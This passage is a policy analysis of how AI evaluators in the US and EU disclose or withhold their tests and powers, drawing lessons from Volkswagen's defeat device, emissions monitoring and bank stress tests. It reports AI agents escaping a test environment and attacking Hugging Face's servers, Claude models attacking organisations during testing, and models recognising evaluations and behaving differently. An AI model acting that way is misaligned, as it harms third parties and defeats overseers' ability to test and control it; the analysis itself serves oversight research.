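The government has explained its reasons only briefly, but the case for some secrecy is strong. A good test of a model's ability to attack computers needs tasks that resemble real attacks. The NSA knows a great deal about breaking into foreign systems, and publishing its tests could reveal weaknesses that nobody has repaired or techniques that the agency uses.

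The models also need protection while the government has them. A hostile state could save years of work by stealing an unreleased model. It would want to know where the government keeps the model, who can use it and which outside companies will receive it next. Each of those facts might look harmless alone but help a spy when combined with the others. Developers hand over their models voluntarily, and they might stop if the government didn't protect their secrets.

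These reasons are strongest for the test items, and even Protect Democracy did not ask for those.

The case for hiding the threshold is also fairly strong. A developer that knew it could make a model score just below it to avoid review. A foreign government might also learn what kind of attack the United States fears most. But the order lets officials share their assessments with developers, which have the most to gain from gaming the test. A developer that doesn't know the threshold may also hold back a harmless model, a problem also seen in bank stress tests. The government could describe the kind of ability that concerns it and keep the exact score secret. Similarly, AISI reports that a model can take over a simulated network but withholds most of its tasks.

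The security reasons for secrecy are much weaker for the procedure. The order already outlines the review, the press has reported further details, and several companies have read the whole framework. Officials could remove the locations, staff names and security arrangements and publish the rest, including the developers' obligations and any right to dispute a finding. The names of the trusted partners deserve more protection, because publishing them would give a hostile state a list of targets.

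Outsiders need to know the procedure to judge whether the government is looking for the right dangers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares this with banking, where outside auditors have to understand how regulators define a violation. Protect Democracy gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, and the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research released their own analysis the same day. About 1,200 AI agents had coordinated, and some 700 had joined the attack. Other researchers could start working on the problem, but they could not find out whether the government's review would catch a similar one.

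Justin Hendrix, editor of Tech Policy Press, a non-profit publication on technology and government, supported the lawsuit in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026). Protect Democracy also pointed out that California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal framework, and might duplicate or contradict its requirements.

The need to keep test results secret depends on timing. A report that an unreleased model is exceptionally good at hacking could encourage someone to steal it. Once the model is on sale, attackers can find out much of this for themselves, and customers need the information more. The government could publish the results after release and leave out details that would help an attacker bypass the safeguards.

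Republican senator Budd (2026) took a similar position in a 26 June letter to two White House officials. He accepted that foreign states might steal American technology or tamper with AI systems, and he praised the NSA's expertise. But he asked the administration to let CAISI continue its work and publish "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's findings helped other researchers and that its reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses about unsafe models. He didn't ask the administration to disclose the NSA's tests, so it could have granted his request without weakening them.

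### Penalties that developers can't predict

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the US government, unlike AISI, can impose a severe penalty. In the speed-trap model, a larger penalty makes developers more careful, but only if being careful makes them less likely to be penalized.

Suppose a developer saves 2 by neglecting its safeguards and loses 10 if the government blocks its model. It thinks a neglected model has a 30% chance of being blocked and a carefully secured one has a 5% chance. Securing the model reduces its expected loss from being blocked from 3 to 0.5. That reduction of 2.5 is more than the 2 it would save through neglect, so the developer secures the model.

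Now suppose the developer can't tell how the government makes its decisions, and thinks that even a secured model has a 15% chance of being blocked. Securing the model then lowers the expected loss from 3 to 1.5, and that reduction of 1.5 is less than the cost of 2. The government blocks more of the careful developers' models than before, and developers have less reason to be careful.

The events of June could have given developers this impression. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but its findings had little influence on the decision. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A developer who believes this may spend more on lobbying and less on safeguards. The government would help restore the incentive if it published its criteria for blocking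 a model and followed them, which it could do without releasing any test items.

### Protected strength or hidden weakness

The US government's silence is consistent with either excellent tests or very weak ones. A Semafor column argued that fears of the government hiding something were misplaced because "there isn't a ball to hide yet", meaning that the government might not have developed a proper way to evaluate the models. The 60-day deadline makes this plausible, though the NSA may already have had suitable tests.

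The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, was also sceptical. Its *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), published two weeks after the order, argued that cuts to federal agencies, contradictory aims and the influence of outside interests undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. These are reasons to doubt the government's capacity, but they don't measure it, because an agency can lose staff and still have a good team for one task.

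CAISI's capacity is easier to judge than the NSA's. It has $15 million this year, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer reported that one bill would raise its funding to $20 million, while a draft of another would authorise $100 million. Its current budget is a fraction of AISI's, but Transformer described CAISI's technical staff as among the best in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI.

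CAISI's leadership has been less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall then led the centre, which still had no permanent leader in November. It has also had three names: the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI and now CAISSI.

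CAISI formally answers to the Commerce Department through NIST. But the White House removed CAISI's director and stopped its reports, and the order gave the NSA the decision about the threshold. A developer assessing CAISI therefore has to consider both whether its tests are good and whether anyone will act on its findings. Transformer reported that lawmakers have discussed establishing CAISI in law, which would make it harder for an administration to sideline the agency.

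In their documents, developers credit AISI but not CAISI with finding faults, though some of CAISI's findings may be classified. The DeepSeek reports show that CAISI can run a broad, well-documented comparison of open models, but finding flaws in a closed model's safeguards requires different skills.

The NSA's benchmark is much harder to assess because the public can't see its results or learn how often it misses a danger. Classification rules would keep the results secret whether the programme was strong or weak, so the secrecy isn't evidence of either.

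The government could provide better evidence without publishing the benchmark. It could release the number of models it has reviewed, the size of the testing team and the share of reviews that used the full 30 days. Members of Congress with access to classified information could examine the tests in private and say publicly whether they were adequate. NIST already plans a sequestered testbed where researchers can evaluate systems on data they don't control. The public would still have to rely on others to judge the tests, but not on the officials who built them.

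## The European AI Office: legal powers to test and public evidence of capacity

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to order developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to give it access, so it can test these models without the developers' consent. The Office has less choice than AISI or CAISI about what it discloses, because it has to advertise contracts and jobs and answer questions from the European Parliament.

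### From information request to fine

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing strength. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Office demand technical documents, model reports and summaries of training data. Article 92 lets it test a model if that information isn't enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic (large-scale) risk. Article 93 lets it order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

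Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

The Commission can also act before it opens a formal case. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, sets out the procedure for tests and fines. It lets the Commission keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence points, at first sight, to a breach of the Act.

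The enforcement powers start only in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### What a developer learns before a test

The Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", in which it asks the developer about its own tests and safeguards. If it then wants access to the model, the Commission issues a decision that specifies the technical means of access, the parts of the model it needs and the deadline. The decision can also set a minimum speed and volume of queries. *Article 92* of the Act requires the request to state its purpose, the reasons for it and the fines for refusing.

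None of these rules obliges the Commission to show the developer its test questions, but the developer can infer something about the tests from the request. A demand for a large volume of queries suggests automated question sets, while a demand for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, suggests that the Office wants to run or retrain the model itself. If the stated purpose is to investigate cyber risks, the developer also learns the area of the test and, if it hosts the model, could patch it before the deadline.

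The access can go much deeper than the few days of queries that voluntary evaluators sometimes get. The European Commission may ask for source code, weights, the computers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer stop logging the evaluator's activity. This would prevent the developer from reading the evaluator's queries, but the Office would need the technical skill to check that the logging was off.

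The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the test. It has to consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to an expert who isn't independent. This could leave few candidates because, according to Christoph, very few people are qualified to test the most advanced models.

### What contracts and job notices reveal

In 2025 the Office advertised for outside help with its tests. The notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divided the work into six lots. Five covered particular risks:

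- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyber attacks
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI

The sixth was for software and cloud support to test AI agents. The contractors for the five risks would hold workshops to decide which scenarios and thresholds mattered. They would adapt public tests and build new ones that were "private to the Commission". They would also carry out red-teaming and uplift studies on request.

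The notice therefore disclosed most of what the Office intended to test but kept the test items private. It also showed that the Office wanted to buy these tests, presumably because it didn't already have them. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the tender's total value as €9,080,000. If this were split equally, each lot would receive about €1.5 million, or roughly €500,000 a year over three years. The tender comes to about €3 million a year, compared with AISI's budget of £66 million, although it doesn't cover the Office's own staff.

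The winners then disclosed more. FAR.AI (2026), in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, named its two partners and three subcontractors for the weapons lot and said it would also red-team for the manipulation lot. One of the partners, SecureBio (2026), announced that it had previously won a contract from CAISI for the same kind of work. Technopolis Group (2026), in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*, said its work on sociotechnical risks began in January 2026 and would run to the end of 2028.

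Outsiders can use these dates to judge how ready the Office was. The contractors had about seven months to model the risks and build tests before the enforcement powers began, so the private tests were probably new or unfinished in August. A hostile state can also learn from the announcements which small organisations may hold the Commission's private tests. The implementing rules require the Commission to assess the security of the experts it appoints, but publishing the organisations' names makes their security more important.

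Job notices provide similar evidence. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 enforcement posts for 2027, which the Commission said it might postpone or cancel depending on the budget. The posts were for specialists in model evaluation, jailbreaks, cyber attacks and weapons risks, as well as lawyers, administrators and people who could model the incentives that regulation creates. Advertising for these specialists doesn't prove that the Office has none, since it may be adding to those it already employs.

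The terms of employment are a better guide to how hard the posts will be to fill. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six. Applicants must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. The citizenship and language requirements exclude many of the people who know how to test advanced models, including most who work for American companies.

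Developers can learn the Office's approximate size from its contract and vacancy notices, but not how well it tests. The notices don't disclose how many models the Office has tested, how much computing power it uses per task or how often it misses a fault.

### The argument over staffing

Published headcounts have risen since 2024, but they count different groups.

| Date | Staff reported | Source |
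|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85, with about 30 implementing the AI Act | Voss |
| 2025 | More than 125 | Transformer |
| First half of 2026 | More than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| Around August 2026 | 71 in the two enforcement units | Politis |

Axel Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament, called the Office "massively understaffed" in *Getting serious about AI rules* and wanted more than 200 people implementing the Act the following year. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* noted that the Office had well over 100 responsibilities. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, reported that the lead scientific advisor post was still empty after "dozens of applications". Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising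 general-purpose models by 2030.

The Commission replied to some of these concerns in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model led the Polish member Piotr Müller to ask whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that most of the AI safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security, and that the EU's cyber security agency also provided support. She also said that access to models would become mandatory in August.

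This answer is reasonable for cyber attacks but weaker for biological weapons, where the Office depends on contractors. Mandatory access doesn't help an evaluator that lacks the staff to use it. The Office has since filled some gaps. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, became chief scientific adviser and that the 60-member scientific panel has held its first meeting. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), which has two researchers on the panel, lists testing models' abilities, cyber attacks and measuring computing power among the panel's areas of expertise. But panel members are independent advisers, so they don't add 60 testers to the Office's staff.

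The Commission has also conceded that it needs more capacity. In July 2026, it promised an EU evaluation capacity covering cyber security, which it expected to be operational in 2027 (*Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*). Developers could conclude that the Office would be weaker until then.

### Whether the fines deter

A large fine can compensate for a low chance of discovery, as in the speed-trap model. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion could save €30 million by neglecting a risk. The maximum fine would be €600 million, so a 5% chance of receiving it would cancel the gain. But if the company expects a fine of only €60 million, the chance has to be 50%, and doubts about the Office's tests matter much more.

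The Office's technical capacity matters less for breaches that it can detect without testing. It doesn't need AI experts to notice that a company has refused access or missed a deadline. It can also get a developer's internal test results, and fine the developer for supplying misleading ones. Politis reports that the Office has separate channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on a developer's model. A developer may therefore worry that its own employees will report it, even if it doubts the Office's technical ability. These methods would not expose a dangerous ability that nobody at the company had looked for.

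The Office's future capacity also matters because the implementing rules let the Commission impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ends. Each investigative step restarts the five years, normally up to a limit of ten. In the example with the €600 million fine, a developer might neglect the risk if it considers only the 3% chance of discovery this year. If it expects the Office to improve and puts the chance over five years at 15%, the expected fine is €90 million, more than it would save by neglecting the risk. Credible plans to hire can therefore deter developers before the new staff arrive, although evidence may be harder to find by the time they do.

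Christoph compares the Office with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of getting its powers under the Act, but didn't fine any platform in the first year. Christoph argues that platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating, but gives no measurements of the change.

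The Office has also indicated that companies that sign its voluntary code of practice can expect more trust, and that those that don't can expect more requests for information. This resembles an announced crackdown on one group, except that a company can leave the group by signing. That is useful if signing makes a company safer, but otherwise it gives a careless company an easy way to avoid scrutiny.

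### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first prominent use of the powers concerns attacks that the companies had already disclosed, one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and others by Anthropic's Claude model on three organisations during testing. In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail and asked whether the attacks had affected organisations in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

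Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was "currently assessing" the replies. As of 6 December it had not announced a formal case.

The Act exempts research, which may cover the attacks because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had already disputed the Act's reach in October. If the exemption applies, the maximum fine is irrelevant to this kind of accident, however skilled the Office's investigators are.

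The inquiries test the Office's willingness to use its powers more than its ability to find faults, because the attack on Hugging Face was already well documented. Finding an undisclosed attack, or an error in the companies' accounts of the attacks they had reported, would be better evidence of the Office's technical capacity.

### Contesting a finding

Before it fines a developer, the Commission has to send its preliminary findings and let the developer respond. The developer gets at least 21 days and 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's analysis, described the rights of defence in the draft rules as "tightly structured". Three weeks could be very short for a company that has to reproduce a complicated test, though the Commission can allow more time.

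Article 8 of the implementing rules also gives the developer access to the Commission's file. The developer receives every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential information removed, so it will see at least part of any test report the Commission relies on.

A small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see much more. The developer hires them, but they can't be its employees or tell it what they read. They normally see unredacted documents on the file, and the Commission can require them to read these on its premises. This arrangement could let independent experts look for mistakes in a sealed test without giving the questions to the people who train the model. They might catch mistakes like AISI's faulty instructions to its agents in July 2026.

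However, the right of access excludes the internal documents of the Commission and its scientific panel. The rules don't settle whether this exclusion covers test items, especially those a contractor wrote for the Commission. If so, even the outside experts may be unable to tell whether a model failed because of a dangerous fault or a badly written task. A developer could then argue in court that it never had a fair chance to respond, much as American banks have complained about secret stress-test models.

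The Commission can reduce this problem by using a private test to discover a flaw, then basing its case on one attack that the developer can reproduce, or on the developer's own documents. That would be harder if the case depended on a success rate across hundreds of private tasks, because the developer could reasonably ask how the Commission chose and graded them.

Many cases may end early, because a developer can offer to fix a systemic risk and the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. The developer gets access to the file only after the preliminary findings, so a settlement before then would keep the tests secret from the developer and leave nobody outside the Commission able to check them.

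## Vehicle emissions and air quality: published tests and schedules

Car makers know how regulators will test their vehicles in the laboratory. US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulations specify how fast a car must go at each moment of a test. The main test, the Federal Test Procedure, simulates city driving and lasts 1,874 seconds. The car runs on rollers while equipment collects its exhaust for analysis.

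The EPA publishes all this for practical reasons. Carmakers run the tests themselves and submit the results, and the EPA then repeats the tests on a selection of cars. A fixed procedure also makes results comparable between laboratories and companies, but a car's computer can recognise it.

### How Volkswagen passed

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected an emissions test, turned the pollution controls fully on during the test, and weakened them in normal driving. US law calls this a defeat device. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 such vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. Cars with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health, and those with 3.0-litre engines emitted up to nine times. ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025)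 puts the worldwide total at nearly 11 million vehicles.

The EPA had known about defeat devices since at least 1972, when it warned carmakers that it would refuse to certify cars that had them. Two years later, it found that Volkswagen had failed to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars. From 1998, it required carmakers to disclose and justify every feature that adjusts the pollution controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature, but this rule worked only if they told the truth.

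*EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2018) reports the agency's reasons for missing the fraud. Diesels were a tiny share of American cars, so they didn't seem to merit special attention. Volkswagen hid the software. The EPA also checked manufacturers' results only with the standard tests, so it couldn't catch a device built to pass them.

Outside experts told the inspectors they had expected the threat of penalties and reputational damage to be enough to deter companies from cheating. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,300 for each affected car in the United States, on top of earlier settlements. If cheating had saved the company $300 per car (an invented figure), a 4% chance of discovery would have cancelled the gain. The fine was high, but regulators never tested under the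 conditions in which the cars cheated, which correspond to an unpatrolled road in the speed-trap model.

### The road tests that exposed the gap

Researchers outside government found the problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars in ordinary driving. The university's team fitted portable equipment to the cars and drove them on five routes in California, covering motorways, cities and hills. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*).

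Slides from the university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), identify the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The Jetta exceeded the NOx limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and the Passat by a factor of 5 to 20. The BMW generally stayed within the limit, except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

The high emissions on the road could have had an innocent cause, such as a faulty part or hard driving, but the researchers had checked the cars for faults, and both Volkswagens passed the standard test in a California government laboratory. The road tests also started with warm engines, which should have made the cars cleaner than in a laboratory test with a cold start. Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions about other vehicles from a sample of three. They reported a discrepancy that Volkswagen would have to explain to regulators,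 but didn't accuse anyone of cheating.

The project cost about $69,000, according to CAFEE, so money alone doesn't explain why the EPA hadn't done something similar. According to *EPA to Test Other Diesels*, officials told the car-sales website Cars.com that the agency had concentrated its NOx testing on heavy trucks at motorway speeds. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that roadside sensors in Colorado had picked up the Volkswagens' unusual emissions before the university's study, but nobody had spotted the pattern. The government already had some of the equipment and data it needed but wasn't using them to look for this fault.

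### The EPA's unannounced tests

The EPA publicly accused Volkswagen on 18 September 2015. A week later it wrote to all car makers that it might test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet in normal use (Bunker 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). It warned that the extra tests could delay approval and add mileage to the test cars, but did not describe the tests.

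"We aren't going to tell them what these tests are," Chris Grundler, who ran the EPA's transport office, told reporters. "They don't need to know" (Cook, 2015, *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*). The agency said it had the technology to find defeat devices.

Car makers had some reason to doubt this, since the EPA had just missed an illegal device for about six years. Better evidence came in January 2017, when the agency accused Fiat Chrysler of using one in Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 pickups. By then the EPA's "special testing" included altered versions of the standard tests, entirely new tests and measurements on the road. The EPA Office of Inspector General concluded that these methods could detect cheating like Volkswagen's and that the agency had used them to catch other makers breaking the rules.

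Carmakers could comply without knowing the tests because they knew their legal duty. A car's pollution controls must keep working in normal use, apart from a few stated exceptions, such as protecting the engine from damage. A company that obeys this rule should have little trouble passing an unfamiliar test. Under the White House's AI framework, by contrast, most developers can't read the rules either.

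Secrecy had a drawback inside the agency, though. In 2018 the EPA still had no written procedures for when to use special testing, and the number of staff checking cars had stayed flat since 2012 while their workload grew. The inspectors feared that the agency might drop the programme if its budget was cut. Car makers and the public could have been slow to notice, because they didn't know what the programme consisted of. The inspectors suggested that the EPA should tell car makers its "general parameters" and expectations but keep the methods secret.

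It is hard to tell how much the unannounced tests still miss. The FIA Foundation's *Ford diesel pickup trucks are the highest NOx emitter of its kind* reports American roadside measurements in which Ford's diesel pickups emitted well over the Volkswagens' level of excess NOx. High emissions are a reason to keep measuring a vehicle after the regulator has approved it, though they don't prove that it has a defeat device.

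### Europe's published rules and variable roads

The European Union, by contrast, published the rules of its new road test. The European Commission set up a working group on the test in January 2011, long before the scandal, and its research centre published studies of road testing in 2011 and 2013 (European Commission, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1154*, 2017). By 2016 the Commission had found that diesels emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory (European Commission, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427*, 2016). Road tests became part of the approval process for new models in 2017.

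Under the published rules, a valid test drive lasts 90 to 120 minutes and includes at least 16 km each of urban, rural and motorway driving. The rules also limit temperature, altitude and how aggressively the driver may accelerate. But traffic, weather, gradients and the driver's behaviour vary from one trip to the next, so no two tests are identical.

A maker can still prepare for such a test, but the preparation is mostly useful because a car that stays clean across the permitted range of roads and weather will also be clean on most ordinary journeys. To cheat as Volkswagen did, a maker would need software that could distinguish a test drive from a similar ordinary one. The published test conditions leave some known gaps. For example, they exclude driving at −15°C, so the test would miss heavy pollution at that temperature.

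Varying the conditions also makes the results less precise. The EU allowed for this by letting new diesels emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road, and later 1.5 times. Some of that margin covered measurement uncertainty, and some gave carmakers time to adapt. A regulator that wants a test nobody can prepare for may have to accept a looser pass mark.

The European Commission conceded that one test drive before approval can't cover every relevant condition, so it also wanted tests of cars already in use. It required carmakers to ensure that independent parties could test their cars on public roads, for instance by supplying exhaust pipe adapters and access to the engine computer's signals. The European Union (2018) then added on-road emissions to its checks on cars in use. A carmaker therefore has to consider that people other than its own regulator may test cars it has already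 sold.

### What later measurements show

Emissions from new diesels have fallen sharply. In *Detected or not*, Yang, Rushton and Tate analysed 359,502 roadside measurements of passenger cars in Poland, Italy, the Czech Republic and Switzerland between 2021 and 2023. The instruments shine light through the exhaust of passing cars and measure how much light the gases absorb. At several sites, typical NOx emissions from diesels approved under the road-test rules were close to zero.

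Many of these readings were too low for the instruments to distinguish from no NOx at all. Yang and colleagues estimated the detection limit from electric cars and petrol hybrids, which should emit almost no NOx, so their readings are mostly instrument noise. They set the limit at three times that noise. With the same model of instrument, the limit was 1.26 grams of NOx per kilogram of fuel in a Swiss campaign but 3.78 in Krakow in winter, so a low reading in Krakow was weaker evidence that a vehicle was clean.

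TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) credits the road tests with making diesels meet emission limits. The timing supports this, since emissions had stayed high for years while the laboratory limits became stricter. But there was no comparison group of similar cars without the road tests, and prosecutions and lawsuits also put pressure on makers in the same period. Roadside measurements in Edinburgh and Glasgow showed that average diesel NOx fell by about 60% after the road tests began, but most of the newer diesels were still over the limit.

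Older cars remain a larger problem. ICCT estimates that 16 million diesels with suspicious emissions are still on the road in Europe and the UK, and that 11 million of them have emissions so high that a defeat device is almost certain. Cars from all makers are under suspicion. FIA Foundation's *True data supports revelation that 13 million vehicles on Europe’s roads* reports that an earlier analysis found suspicious results in 85% of tests on diesels built to the Euro 5 standard and 77% of tests on Euro 6 diesels.

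Some of the gap between laboratory and road results arises without a defeat device (software that recognises the test). The EPA Office of Inspector General noted that the gap tends to widen over time as companies tune their cars to do well in the standard tests.

### Air monitors with a public calendar

The EPA also monitors the air itself. Under the Clean Air Act, counties must keep fine particles, such as soot, below national limits. Many monitoring sites collect particles on a filter that staff change and send to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA lets some sites take samples only one day in six. In 1993 it estimated that such a site cost roughly $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling. It publishes each year's sampling calendar in advance.

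Polluters could read the EPA's monitoring schedule in advance, whereas drivers in Rajasthan had to learn from experience where the police were. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to test whether the air was dirtier when the monitors were off. The data provided estimates of the particles in the air, based on their effect on sunlight, in squares of 10 km by 10 km, and covered 1,193 sites in 563 counties between 2001 and 2013.

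Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days, which is similar to the difference between weekdays and weekends. It was flat over the five unmonitored days and fell on the sixth, when it was monitored. The gap was more than 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and there was almost no gap when the air had recently been clean.

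Weather and weekly work patterns are unlikely to explain this, because neither follows a six-day cycle. Zou also found no such dip in places where nobody had a reason to create one: around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. The dip disappeared when the EPA or a state retired a six-day monitor.

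The monitoring schedule seems to have made one day in six cleaner without making the other five dirtier. After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the formerly monitored days but hardly changed on the others. If factories had been moving their dirtiest work to unmonitored days, pollution on those days should have fallen.

It is less clear who was responsible. A single factory has little influence over a county's air and probably wouldn't have known the previous month's readings. Local governments knew the readings, face penalties if the county breaks the limit, and can issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that local governments were about 10% more likely to begin a warning on a monitored day, though the increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product plants, which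 often run below capacity and can adjust their output more easily than power stations can.

Even a small effect can hide a violation. Suppose the annual limit is 15 micrograms per cubic metre and a county averages 14.5 on monitored days. If the air were 7% dirtier on all other days, the true average would be about 15.3, so the county would appear to comply when it didn't.

Random dates, the obvious remedy, are hard to manage when staff have to visit each site and handle the filters. The EPA would also have to share any secret calendar with the local agencies that run the monitors, and those agencies may be the ones gaming the system. Sampling more often is simpler. At sites that sampled one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou still found signs of gaming at some of them. Continuous monitors would remove the problem, but if the trend at the time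 of the study continued, they wouldn't replace all the filters for the finest particles until 2035.

### Capability, method and timing

A regulator can disclose what it is able to measure, how it measures it, and when. Volkswagen exploited the method, which was distinctive enough for its cars to detect a test under way without knowing the date in advance. The counties exploited the timing, because the filters measured accurately but on days that everyone knew.

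| Programme | Method | Timing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory tests before 2015 | Public in full | Recognisable to the car | Volkswagen's software passed them |
| EPA special tests | General types public, details withheld | Partly known, since many take place during approval | Found violations by other makers |
| EU road tests | Public, with variable conditions | Known for approval tests, uncertain for later independent ones | Much lower NOx from new diesels |
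| US air monitors, one day in six | Public | Public a year ahead | Cleaner air on monitored days |

Neither Volkswagen nor the counties gained from learning that the EPA could measure pollution. Volkswagen's plan depended on the EPA not measuring its cars on the road. If the agency had shown in 2008 that it could do this and sometimes did, the plan would have looked much riskier. An honest account of the agency's testing at the time would have made the plan look less risky, because it would have confirmed that the EPA checked carmakers' results only with standard tests. Volkswagen could probably infer this from its own dealings with the agency.

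The European test is evidence against keeping every method secret. Its rules are public, but a car can satisfy them only by behaving roughly as the regulator wants. The detection limits of roadside instruments are also safe to publish, because a car that stays below them must be nearly clean. An AI evaluator may not be able to publish its detection limits as safely, because a model could have a fault too small for the evaluator's tests to find but large enough to help someone cause serious harm.

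### When the maker hasn't decided to cheat

Volkswagen staff wrote the software that recognised the test, and US prosecutors charged six executives and employees. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently, as AISI has seen in a few cases, but its developer may not have intended this or even know about it. Training can reward good behaviour in situations that resemble tests, and the model may not behave the same way elsewhere.

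The EPA Office of Inspector General notes that a defeat device can result from a poor design decision, or from engineers failing to understand how the engine and the pollution controls interact, as well as from an attempt to deceive. The EPA therefore requires carmakers to disclose every feature that could act as a defeat device. This rule is a partial precedent for AI, but developers would struggle to comply with a similar one because they don't write a model's behaviour line by line and can't list features they haven't discovered.

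The threat of prosecution for fraud can't deter a developer from something it hasn't chosen to do, but a penalty for the result, regardless of intent, would at least give the developer a reason to look for the behaviour before an evaluator finds it.

Secrecy has limits because a model sees the questions when it takes the test, even if its developer never does. The model may recognize the test from oddly empty computers or an artificial-looking request. Europe's solution for cars was to make the test so similar to ordinary driving that a car's software would have trouble distinguishing the two.

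AI evaluators can only partly copy the practice of testing cars on ordinary trips. A dirty diesel pollutes on nearly every journey, so almost any trip will expose it. A model's ability to help someone build a weapon shows only when somebody asks for that help, which very few users do. The evaluator therefore has to make unusual and dangerous requests, and the model may infer from them that it is being tested.

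## Bank stress tests: the dispute over secret models

A bank stress test estimates losses in a hypothetical recession, whereas an emissions test measures gas that a car has actually produced. The regulator chooses figures for unemployment, house prices and other conditions in the recession, then uses a statistical model to project how much each bank would lose on its loans and investments. The result can determine how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything, and banks would generally like to hold less of it.

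A bank can't be sure what the regulator will demand unless it knows the stress test model, but knowing the model also lets it look for investments whose risk the model underestimates. American regulators have tried both disclosing their models and keeping them secret.

### The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from American lenders and guarantee them for investors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), used a stress test to set their capital requirements. It had to publish the model and consult the public on it. The test failed to show how short of capital the two companies were, and the government took control of them in September 2008.

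Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, called the test "a spectacular failure". They studied the part of the model that projected losses on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. OFHEO had left the model and its parameters unchanged while the rule was in force. They also found that OFHEO's scenario assumed too mild a fall in house prices.

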